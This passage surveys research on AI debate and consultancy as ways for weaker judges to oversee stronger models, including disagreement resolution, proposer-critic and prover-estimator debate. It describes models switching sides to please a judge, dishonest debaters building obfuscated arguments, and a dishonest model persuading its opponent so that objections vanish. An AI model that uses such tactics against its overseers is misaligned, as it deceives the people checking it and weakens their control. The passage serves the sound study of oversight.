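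An organisation with no sincere dissenter can look outside for one. The Catholic Church had already abolished the office of devil's advocate when it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, and it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Another option is to make the devil's advocate exercise more demanding. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth praises an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. She compares this to a clone of authentic dissent, although one firm's practice is only an anecdote.

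### Why a forced consultant is easy to beat

An AI judge or a human reader usually does not know whether a model believes what it is arguing, so they lack the label that mattered in Nemeth's experiments. Assigning sides can still distort the results, most obviously in consultancy. The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would be right 50 per cent of the time.

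A model does much better when it argues for its own answer than when it is assigned one. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that their strongest model, asked directly, chose the correct answer from two options on 84 per cent of the questions where no text was hidden from the judge. If the model argued for the answers it chose, a judge who always believed it would also be right 84 per cent of the time. Debate can therefore beat a consultant assigned a side and still be less accurate than asking the model directly.

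To make a fairer comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused conversations they had already run with assigned sides. For "open consultancy", they kept those in which the consultant had been assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. For "open debate", they treated the debater assigned that answer as the protagonist. Its opponent still had to defend the other answer, so only the protagonist was arguing for the answer it would have chosen.

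In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they did slightly worse when the protagonist was right but much better when it was wrong. An opponent therefore casts some doubt on good answers but also exposes bad ones. Whether adding one is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong.

Suppose judges accept 90 per cent of a lone consultant's right answers and reject 30 per cent of its wrong ones, while in debate they accept 80 per cent of the right answers and reject 60 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 84 per cent of the time, judges are right in 80 per cent of consultancies (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3) and 77 per cent of debates. If the model is right 71 per cent of the time, as Kenton and colleagues' was on questions with images, judges are right in 73 per cent of consultancies and 74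 per cent of debates. At these rates, the two methods are equally accurate when the model is right 75 per cent of the time.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong measure for training. A developer who rewards a model whenever it convinces the judge will reinforce the model's mistakes if the judge rarely catches them. Open debate reinforces fewer mistakes, even when the judge would be more accurate overall with a lone consultant.

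### Arguing with and against a belief

Kenton and colleagues inferred which side a model would have chosen. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose for themselves, on questions of morals and opinion that have no agreed answer. They asked each of four models 300 questions five times and took a model's most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

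Before each debate or consultancy, the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's belief and asked the model which side it wanted. For example, if a model put duty above retribution, they told it that the judge was vindictive and sympathised with vigilantes. Models often gave up their own view and chose the side the judge seemed likely to favour. They rarely did so without a description of the judge. A model that is free to choose its side therefore doesn't always choose the one it believes, and an overseer who wants its sincere view should not reveal his own opinion first.

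In the debates, models argued both for and against their beliefs. The judge, a weaker model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), had instructions to be objective and did not play the character. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

But when the researchers asked another model, GPT-5, to compare individual arguments without telling it what the writers believed, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The researchers suggest this may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI.

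The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at once, Haiku chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues accept that Haiku's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. If Haiku shares many moral views with the debaters, which is plausible for models with similar training, a debater defending its own belief would often be defending the judge's belief too, and could win with the weaker argument. Since the questions have no answer key, the experiment cannot show whether sincere arguments led the judge towards the truth.

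This evidence complements Nemeth's. Her dissenters all used the same script, so only the listeners' knowledge of the speaker could make a difference. Haiku had no information about what the debaters believed, so any effect had to come from the arguments or from its own opinions. In a real meeting, both the arguments and the listeners' knowledge can favour a sincere dissenter.

### Letting the models concede

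In ordinary debate a model cannot give up, even if its opponent has persuaded it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models had to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once, and say which intermediate result was needed. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, from 3 + 3, but never produced a calculation that used it. GPT-4o conceded that its opponent's solution was valid but still defended 6 for all five rounds, arguing that fractions were complicated.

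Jiang and colleagues' alternative, disagreement resolution, borrows from human mediation. It works as follows:

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. If they disagree, the process continues.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step that causes the disagreement.
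3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. It then restates its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The models repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads their final positions and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer that both models support.

The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. They compared it with a debate in which each model had to stick to its first answer, and with two consultants who argued separately without seeing each other's work. The figures are averages for two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

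| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, but debate did slightly worse than chance. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50 per cent. The judges would also have done better overall by always accepting the stronger model's first answer. With GPT-4o and Claude, even showing the judges two separate arguments worked better than letting the models confer.

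An overseer may not know which model is stronger, though, and disagreement resolution looks better in a second test. The researchers chose questions on which each model was right about half the time, so trusting either one would score about 50 per cent. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and averaged about 59 per cent across them, against 42 for debate. The models must have got something useful from each other's reasoning.

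With GPT-4o and Claude as the advisers, Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they did unaided. The weakest judge did 6.3 percentage points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but the two stronger judges did better with debate, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. A capable judge can apparently learn from seeing two positions attacked, and loses that opportunity when the advisers resolve their disagreement first.

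### Agreement on a wrong answer

The judge's ability matters little in disagreement resolution because the models usually end up agreeing. Let *T* be the share of questions on which both models end up right, *D* the share on which they still disagree, and *q* the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, its accuracy is about *T* + *qD*. In debate the models never agree, so *D* is 1 and accuracy is about *q*, which is close to one half for a weak judge. In disagreement resolution, the models agreed on 607 of 619 completed questions, so *D* was only about 0.02 and accuracy depended almost entirely on *T*.

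The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could have rejected the agreed answers but accepted 605 of the 607. Jiang and colleagues see this insensitivity to the judge as an advantage when the judge is weak. It also means the debating models were making the decision. This resembles one of the advisory malfunctions Alexander George listed, in which advisers privately agree on a recommendation. The AI judge did receive the reasons for the agreed answer, but it no longer had an opponent arguing against them.

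Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 229 of the 619 verdicts were wrong, and the results imply that at least 215 of those were agreement traps. So in more than a third of the questions, a model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The worst results came from GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Claude's first answers were right 64 per cent of the time, but after the two models had conferred, the judges were right only 38 per cent of the time.

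Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the models are reasonably well calibrated, meaning roughly that their confidence matches how often they are right. They measure calibration by the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if its answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower scores are better. The proof guarantees an accuracy of only about 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of the two models' scores, so β must be below 0.0625 for the guarantee to beat a coin toss.

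The models in the experiments fell far short of this. The researchers counted "high" confidence as 0.75, so a "high" rating scores 0.0625 when the answer is right and 0.5625 when it is wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 on its right answers and 0.54 on its wrong ones, so it was almost always highly confident in both. Averaged over all their moves, the four models scored between 0.24 and 0.27, while constant "medium" ratings would score 0.25. The theorem therefore does not explain why the method worked in these experiments, and a judge would have learned almost nothing from the confidence ratings.

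A concession is weak evidence that the other side is right. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86 per cent of its moves. Claude changed its answer less often, but it switched from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Newer models may concede more selectively, but an overseer should check that they do before relying on their agreement.

The method also assumes that the models are honest. Disagreement resolution is probably more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate is, although Jiang and colleagues say the two are similarly vulnerable. In debate, an honest opponent keeps objecting until the end and the judge sees both answers, whereas in disagreement resolution a dishonest model can remove the objection by persuading its opponent.

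The researchers instructed one model either to seek agreement or to resist it, and accuracy on 126 science questions stayed between 66.7 and 68.3 per cent. This result is only slightly reassuring, because neither instruction required the model to defend an answer it would otherwise label false.

The experiments also left out questions on which both models were wrong from the start. If they give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to resolve. Assigned debate still produces an objection in that case, which is the best reason to keep it, especially when the debaters are copies of one model. An overseer could let two models confer and then assign a third to attack whatever they agree on. Jiang and colleagues did not test this combination. The experiments on people suggest that such a critic would be less useful than one that really disagreed, but better than none.

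## When does AI debate help a weaker judge?

AI debate has helped weaker judges most reliably when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, debate has made some judges more accurate, made no difference to others and made a few less accurate. The best explanation so far is that an opponent helps if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge uses its objections. This explanation comes from an experiment with only five pairs of models, and some results still don't fit it.

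### Early experiments with hidden texts

In the first tests, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers to hard questions about long stories. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

In 2023 Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions with experienced debaters, and human judges answered more accurately after a debate than after questioning a single consultant. The researchers estimated that the highest accuracy a judge could reach was about 92.5 per cent. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time. Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that it did little to mislead judges as a lone consultant.

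AI debaters were more useful a few months later. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. These are the judges' accuracies in the two studies:

| Advisers and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advising people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
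| AI advising people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| AI advising people (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI advising AI (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 54 per cent in the last row is easy to beat. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, even though half the consultants were defending wrong answers. The human judges were harder to fool, so their ten-point gain from debate is more informative.

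Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. An AI judge did best with the quotations alone, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with the arguments alone. The arguments apparently let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters, and extra rounds did not help AI judges. These debates brought out missing evidence, but we can learn little from them about whether an opponent helps a judge to reason.

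### When nothing is hidden

In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of 128 questions from each of nine collections, and four models acted as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, all the judges except the weakest did better with a debate than alone. But every judge did best when given the text, so an overseer who has time to read it should probably do that instead of relying on a debate.

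Results varied more on questions of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge where the judge had the same material as the debaters:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate.

Kenton and colleagues consider the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges the most informative about oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters it was judging.

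They also examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it. The other 12 were about questions designed to attract common false answers. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had read them in a way that suited its answer.

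### A critic who is free to agree

The judges in the logic puzzles often had a sound objection in front of them and did not use it. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published an experiment that helps explain when a judge will use one. They used newer models and a different format, called proposer-critic debate. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic says whether it is right. The critic may agree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. A weaker judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect.

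For comparison, the same proposer defended the same solution to the judge without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the right new grid. The judges could see each problem and the proposed solution in full, but they were weaker solvers than the models they judged. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles unaided, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

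Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge can achieve high accuracy just by approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the label "correct" and one for "incorrect". The F1 score for "correct" is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of correct answers the judge labelled "correct", *b* is the number of incorrect answers it labelled "correct", and *c* is the number of correct answers it did not label "correct". The score for "incorrect" is calculated the same way.

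If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is 80 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44. Another judge approves 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 incorrect ones. It is 84 per cent accurate, with F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.60 and a macro-F1 of 0.75. Its accuracy is only four points higher than the first judge's, but its macro-F1 is 31 points higher, so the macro-F1 gains below are not the number of extra answers the judge got right per hundred.

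The last two columns show how often the judge, when it reached the right verdict, had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
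| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. The experiment was large enough that a gain of more than about three to five points is unlikely for the pairs in the last two rows, but it could have missed a smaller one.

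Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. A critic could name an input on which a program failed, or an example grid that did not fit the proposed rule. Opus 4.5 had instead been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the critic gave it reasons to accept more of them.

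### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. They measured the judge's ability by showing it the solution without any arguments. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that benefited. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge could learn little from the critic.

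Debate can fail to help even when the debating models are better at checking solutions than at finding them. All the debating models, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing, solved between 60 and 74 per cent of the tasks but judged between 76 and 91 per cent of solutions correctly.

The other condition is that the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. The judges that benefited nearly always worked through the problem themselves, whether or not there was a critic. The gpt-oss judge usually did so when it heard only the proposer, but with a critic present it tended to summarise the two sides' arguments. When it saw just the critic's opening statement, it worked through the problem in only 16 per cent of cases.

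The evidence for this condition is weaker. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. No pair combined a better critic with a judge that didn't check, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a judge would have benefited. Checking would matter more if the critic were often wrong or had a reason to mislead.

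Elasky and colleagues say that five pairs are too few to establish a law. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability.

A further test supports the condition about the critic's ability. The researchers gave the debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 without a critic, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 with one. The critic's contribution shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the new judge could already find most of the errors on its own.

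The measured benefit of a critic also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example, and in some debates the smaller Qwen judge invented counterexamples with arithmetic mistakes. A simpler prompt raised this judge's score without a critic to 0.77, which reduced the gain from adding a critic to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable for this pair. They did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the larger gains there may also depend on the wording. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

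### One objection was enough

Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who read only the critic's opening statement and judges who read the whole debate gave the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Earlier experiments had also found little benefit from extra rounds.

The critic of a computer program can often go straight to an input that breaks it, and the judge can test that input at once. Bob, by contrast, needed several rounds to expose Alice's false count of primes. Rebuttals might help more on problems that need several steps of narrowing. They might also help more in training, which this experiment did not cover.

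On the programming problems, the researchers also tried two consultants who separately wrote and defended their own solutions. This made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. The critic therefore helped by examining the first solution, not merely by giving the judge more to read.

### What judges believed beforehand

A judge who is right after a debate may have known the answer before it began. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested the judges alone in a separate condition. In the experiments that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, every judge answered the question before and after the debate, so the researchers could count the wrong beliefs that debate corrected and the right beliefs that it overturned.

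They chose ten scientific and technical subjects on which non-experts would have a vague opinion but little knowledge. For example, researchers had already photographed a black hole when the pandemic prevented them from taking a new picture in 2020. Someone who thinks that nobody can photograph a black hole is likely to accept the false claim that researchers suspended their attempts that year for lack of progress. About half the participants began with the correct general belief.

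Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate. It fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single consultant, although they became more confident. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started well below the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, so some improvement was likely even if its members had guessed again. With about a hundred people in each group, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

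Results from two more groups in the same project make the benefit more believable. Members of these groups each read a debate alone, then discussed it with others. After the reading but before the discussion, accuracy had risen from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other. Neither rise was significant by itself, but average accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48 to 58 per cent. Debate therefore probably helps people on such questions, though they still got about four in ten wrong.

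People's confidence was a partial guide to which verdicts to trust. Those who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all participants. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges could rely on verified quotations, answers given with similar confidence were right 94 per cent of the time.

Other research on single advisers helps explain why consultancy did so little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models argued for true and false claims. When people were unsure, both kinds of claim were equally persuasive. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But few people started out that confident, and 45 per cent of answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

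A single adviser can still be useful if nobody makes it argue for wrong answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people discuss hard questions with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

### Weaker models as judges

The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments knew much more than the human ones to begin with. These are their accuracies when the researchers had not told them what to believe:

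| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, was no better than chance after hearing both sides. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent, with a single consultant.

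These models had less to gain because they already knew most of the facts. The researchers therefore instructed models to hold a correct or incorrect general belief and repeated the experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o from 54 to 61, but the other three larger models showed no clear change.

The averages combine changes in opposite directions. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges, accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent for those with the correct belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent for those with the incorrect one. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever belief the judge started with. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell even further when it was given the incorrect belief, from 17 to 6 per cent.

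An instructed belief is a poor substitute for a real one, though. The model had instructions both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence about whether it could recognise the better argument.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people are likely to have firmer opinions. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in that study. People's accuracy improved less than in the 2026 experiments, but they also started out more accurate. AI judges with a persona did better than both people and AI judges without one. Carro and colleagues induced beliefs in a similar way but did not find this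 advantage. They suggest their instructions may have overridden the models' own knowledge to a different degree.

### How large a gap can debate bridge?

Debate seems to work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to follow them. In the Qwen results, the benefit shrinks as the judge's ability approaches the critic's. Two weak judges, Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma-3-4B in 2026, did better without debate.

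In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system widens. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess, in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in computer code, and a wargame. Elasky and colleagues report that, at a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in the debate game. But in every game, it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

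The 2024 experiments seem to show the opposite. Khan and colleagues found that the same judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect in the same direction across more tasks. In Khan and colleagues' accuracy tests, the debaters were copies of one model, so making it stronger also helped the side with the right answer find better quotations. This may explain much of the difference, but it gives little reassurance to an overseer whose honest adviser is not improving as fast as a dishonest one.

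### Why the results conflict

Whether the judges lacked evidence explains the largest differences. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judges could not have known what happened in the story, so they began near 50 per cent and almost any genuine quotation was useful. Carro and colleagues, whose AI judges already had most of the relevant facts from training, suggest that debate is better at supplying information a judge lacks than at changing a belief the judge already holds.

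Whether debate appears to help can also depend on the baseline. On Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text questions, debate did better than a consultant with an assigned side and most judges working alone, but worse than judges who had the text. Elasky and colleagues' gains are more impressive than most because their consultant defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

Faulty answer keys have also caused some of the disagreement. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, on a different set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90 per cent of the wrong programs after a debate and 30 per cent when they saw the program alone. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks and their tests. One task required a value for each day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced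 ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

The evidence is less clear on whether judges should do their own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that telling a judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suspected that weak judges preferred their own poor reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. In 2026, however, the judges that benefited from debate were the ones that did their own checking. The difference may be that newer models make fewer mistakes when they check, but the Qwen judge still invented counterexamples, and nobody has compared old and new judges on the same tasks.

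It is also unknown why people gained from Carro and colleagues' debates when small models did not. If the gap in knowledge were all that mattered, people should have done badly, because they knew the least. People may be better than small models at following an argument about an unfamiliar subject. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may do worse because developers train them to answer questions directly and seldom to judge disputes. The debates were also easy for people to follow, since each covered a single factual claim in at most 600 words. People might do no better than the small models at judging an argument about a long computer program.

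## How do competing advisers mislead a judge?

Two opposing advisers can still lead a judge to the wrong answer. A debater may build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The judge may lean towards one side before the debate starts, and training may teach the debaters to exploit such weaknesses. Both sides may also make the same mistake, in which case the judge never hears about it. Researchers have proposed a fix for each of these problems, but so far the fixes have only partly worked.

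### Obfuscated arguments

Alice's false count of primes failed because Bob knew the right count for every range and could trace the error to a single number. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when the honest debater lacks that knowledge. In its experiments, people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater knew must exist but could not locate. Barnes and Christiano called such an argument an obfuscated argument.

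Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number from cryptography, but a small number shows how it works. A quick calculation can show that 8,633 is not prime without finding its factors. A number that is not prime must have a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. The dishonest debater says that 8,633 is prime because no number from 2 to 50 divides it and no number from 51 to 92 does either. One of these two claims must be false, and the honest debater can find out which by trying the candidates, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. With 617 digits that search is hopeless, so the honest debater can only say that one of the claims is wrong, not which one. The dishonest debater can reply that some step must be wrong in the proof that the quick calculation works.

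A judge who checks a few steps of a long argument at random will probably miss a single flaw, and the flawed argument will then look as good as an honest one of the same length.

Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might see through this example, since a proof about a calculation is much easier to check than a claim about all possible factors. The physics debates were harder to judge. A dishonest debater can rest a false answer on related claims that each have roughly an even chance of being true. With ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, but neither side knows which are false. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In one case the honest side needed about 30 claims to set out less than half of its argument. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought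 was probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, or if the argument would still hold despite several flaws. This excludes much of what experts know. An expert's long experience may justify 90 per cent confidence in a claim, even if the expert can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. A diplomat who has seen similar plans fail could lose in the same way to a planner with a long, orderly paper. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy. Their evidence came from debates among the researchers and people they had recruited, so it shows that obfuscation can work but not how often trained models would use it.

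### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out these rules:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits the case for it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
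3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

In earlier versions, Bob chose which subclaim to attack. Now Alice has to choose, and she gains only if Bob's probability for that subclaim is wrong in the direction she named.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one of the four is false, so he gives each a 75 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says his figure is too low. If a person judges that subclaim, she gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, so her average gain is zero. Bob has rejected her overall claim without finding the error.

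Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing computer code. A reviewer often cannot find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if no single test is convincing. If her code fails in a way that neither she nor Bob can identify, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

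They proved that an honest Bob can hold his own on average against a dishonest Alice while using about as much computing power as she does. But the computing power he needs includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 4,096 with four subclaims and about a billion with ten, so Alice has to split her case into very few parts at a time.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim she raises and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. For example, suppose eight of twelve studies support a drug, and two of the eight, chosen at random, are overturned. Each supporting study has a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so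 ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because one error at a random step gives each step a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong but always breaks the chain.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this deliberately because their rules cannot separate true unstable arguments from false ones. The rules protect the judge from obfuscated arguments but also exclude some of the honest ones that Barnes and Christiano wanted to save. A long legal or scientific case with many independent pieces of evidence should do better under these rules than a long deduction.

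Training may be difficult even with stable arguments. The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels in the breakdown. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while a single round can be worth up to 1. Random variation could easily hide such a small advantage. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

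In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the method, training language models on long-text reasoning tasks whose answers they could check. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### A judge who expects the model to be right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who knows that an AI model is usually right has a good reason to lean towards its answer, and may then stop looking for mistakes.

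In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could consult a model that the researchers told them was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. Everyone then questioned the model freely.

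People were right 55 per cent of the time before consulting the model and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting its direct answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reading both sides made people harder to sway. On average, they raised the odds they gave the model's answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who had not read both sides. Someone who began undecided would end up about 74 per cent sure of the model's answer instead of 83. People who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The benefit nearly disappeared in the overall figures because the model was wrong only a quarter of the time. People who had read both arguments also gave probabilities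 that were somewhat further from the truth than those given by people who had not read the arguments.

In a second study, two groups read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also had GPT-4's advice on how to research the claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the advice gave no overall advantage.

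Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded simply by answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on everything else. That strategy stops working once the model knows nearly everything its overseers know.

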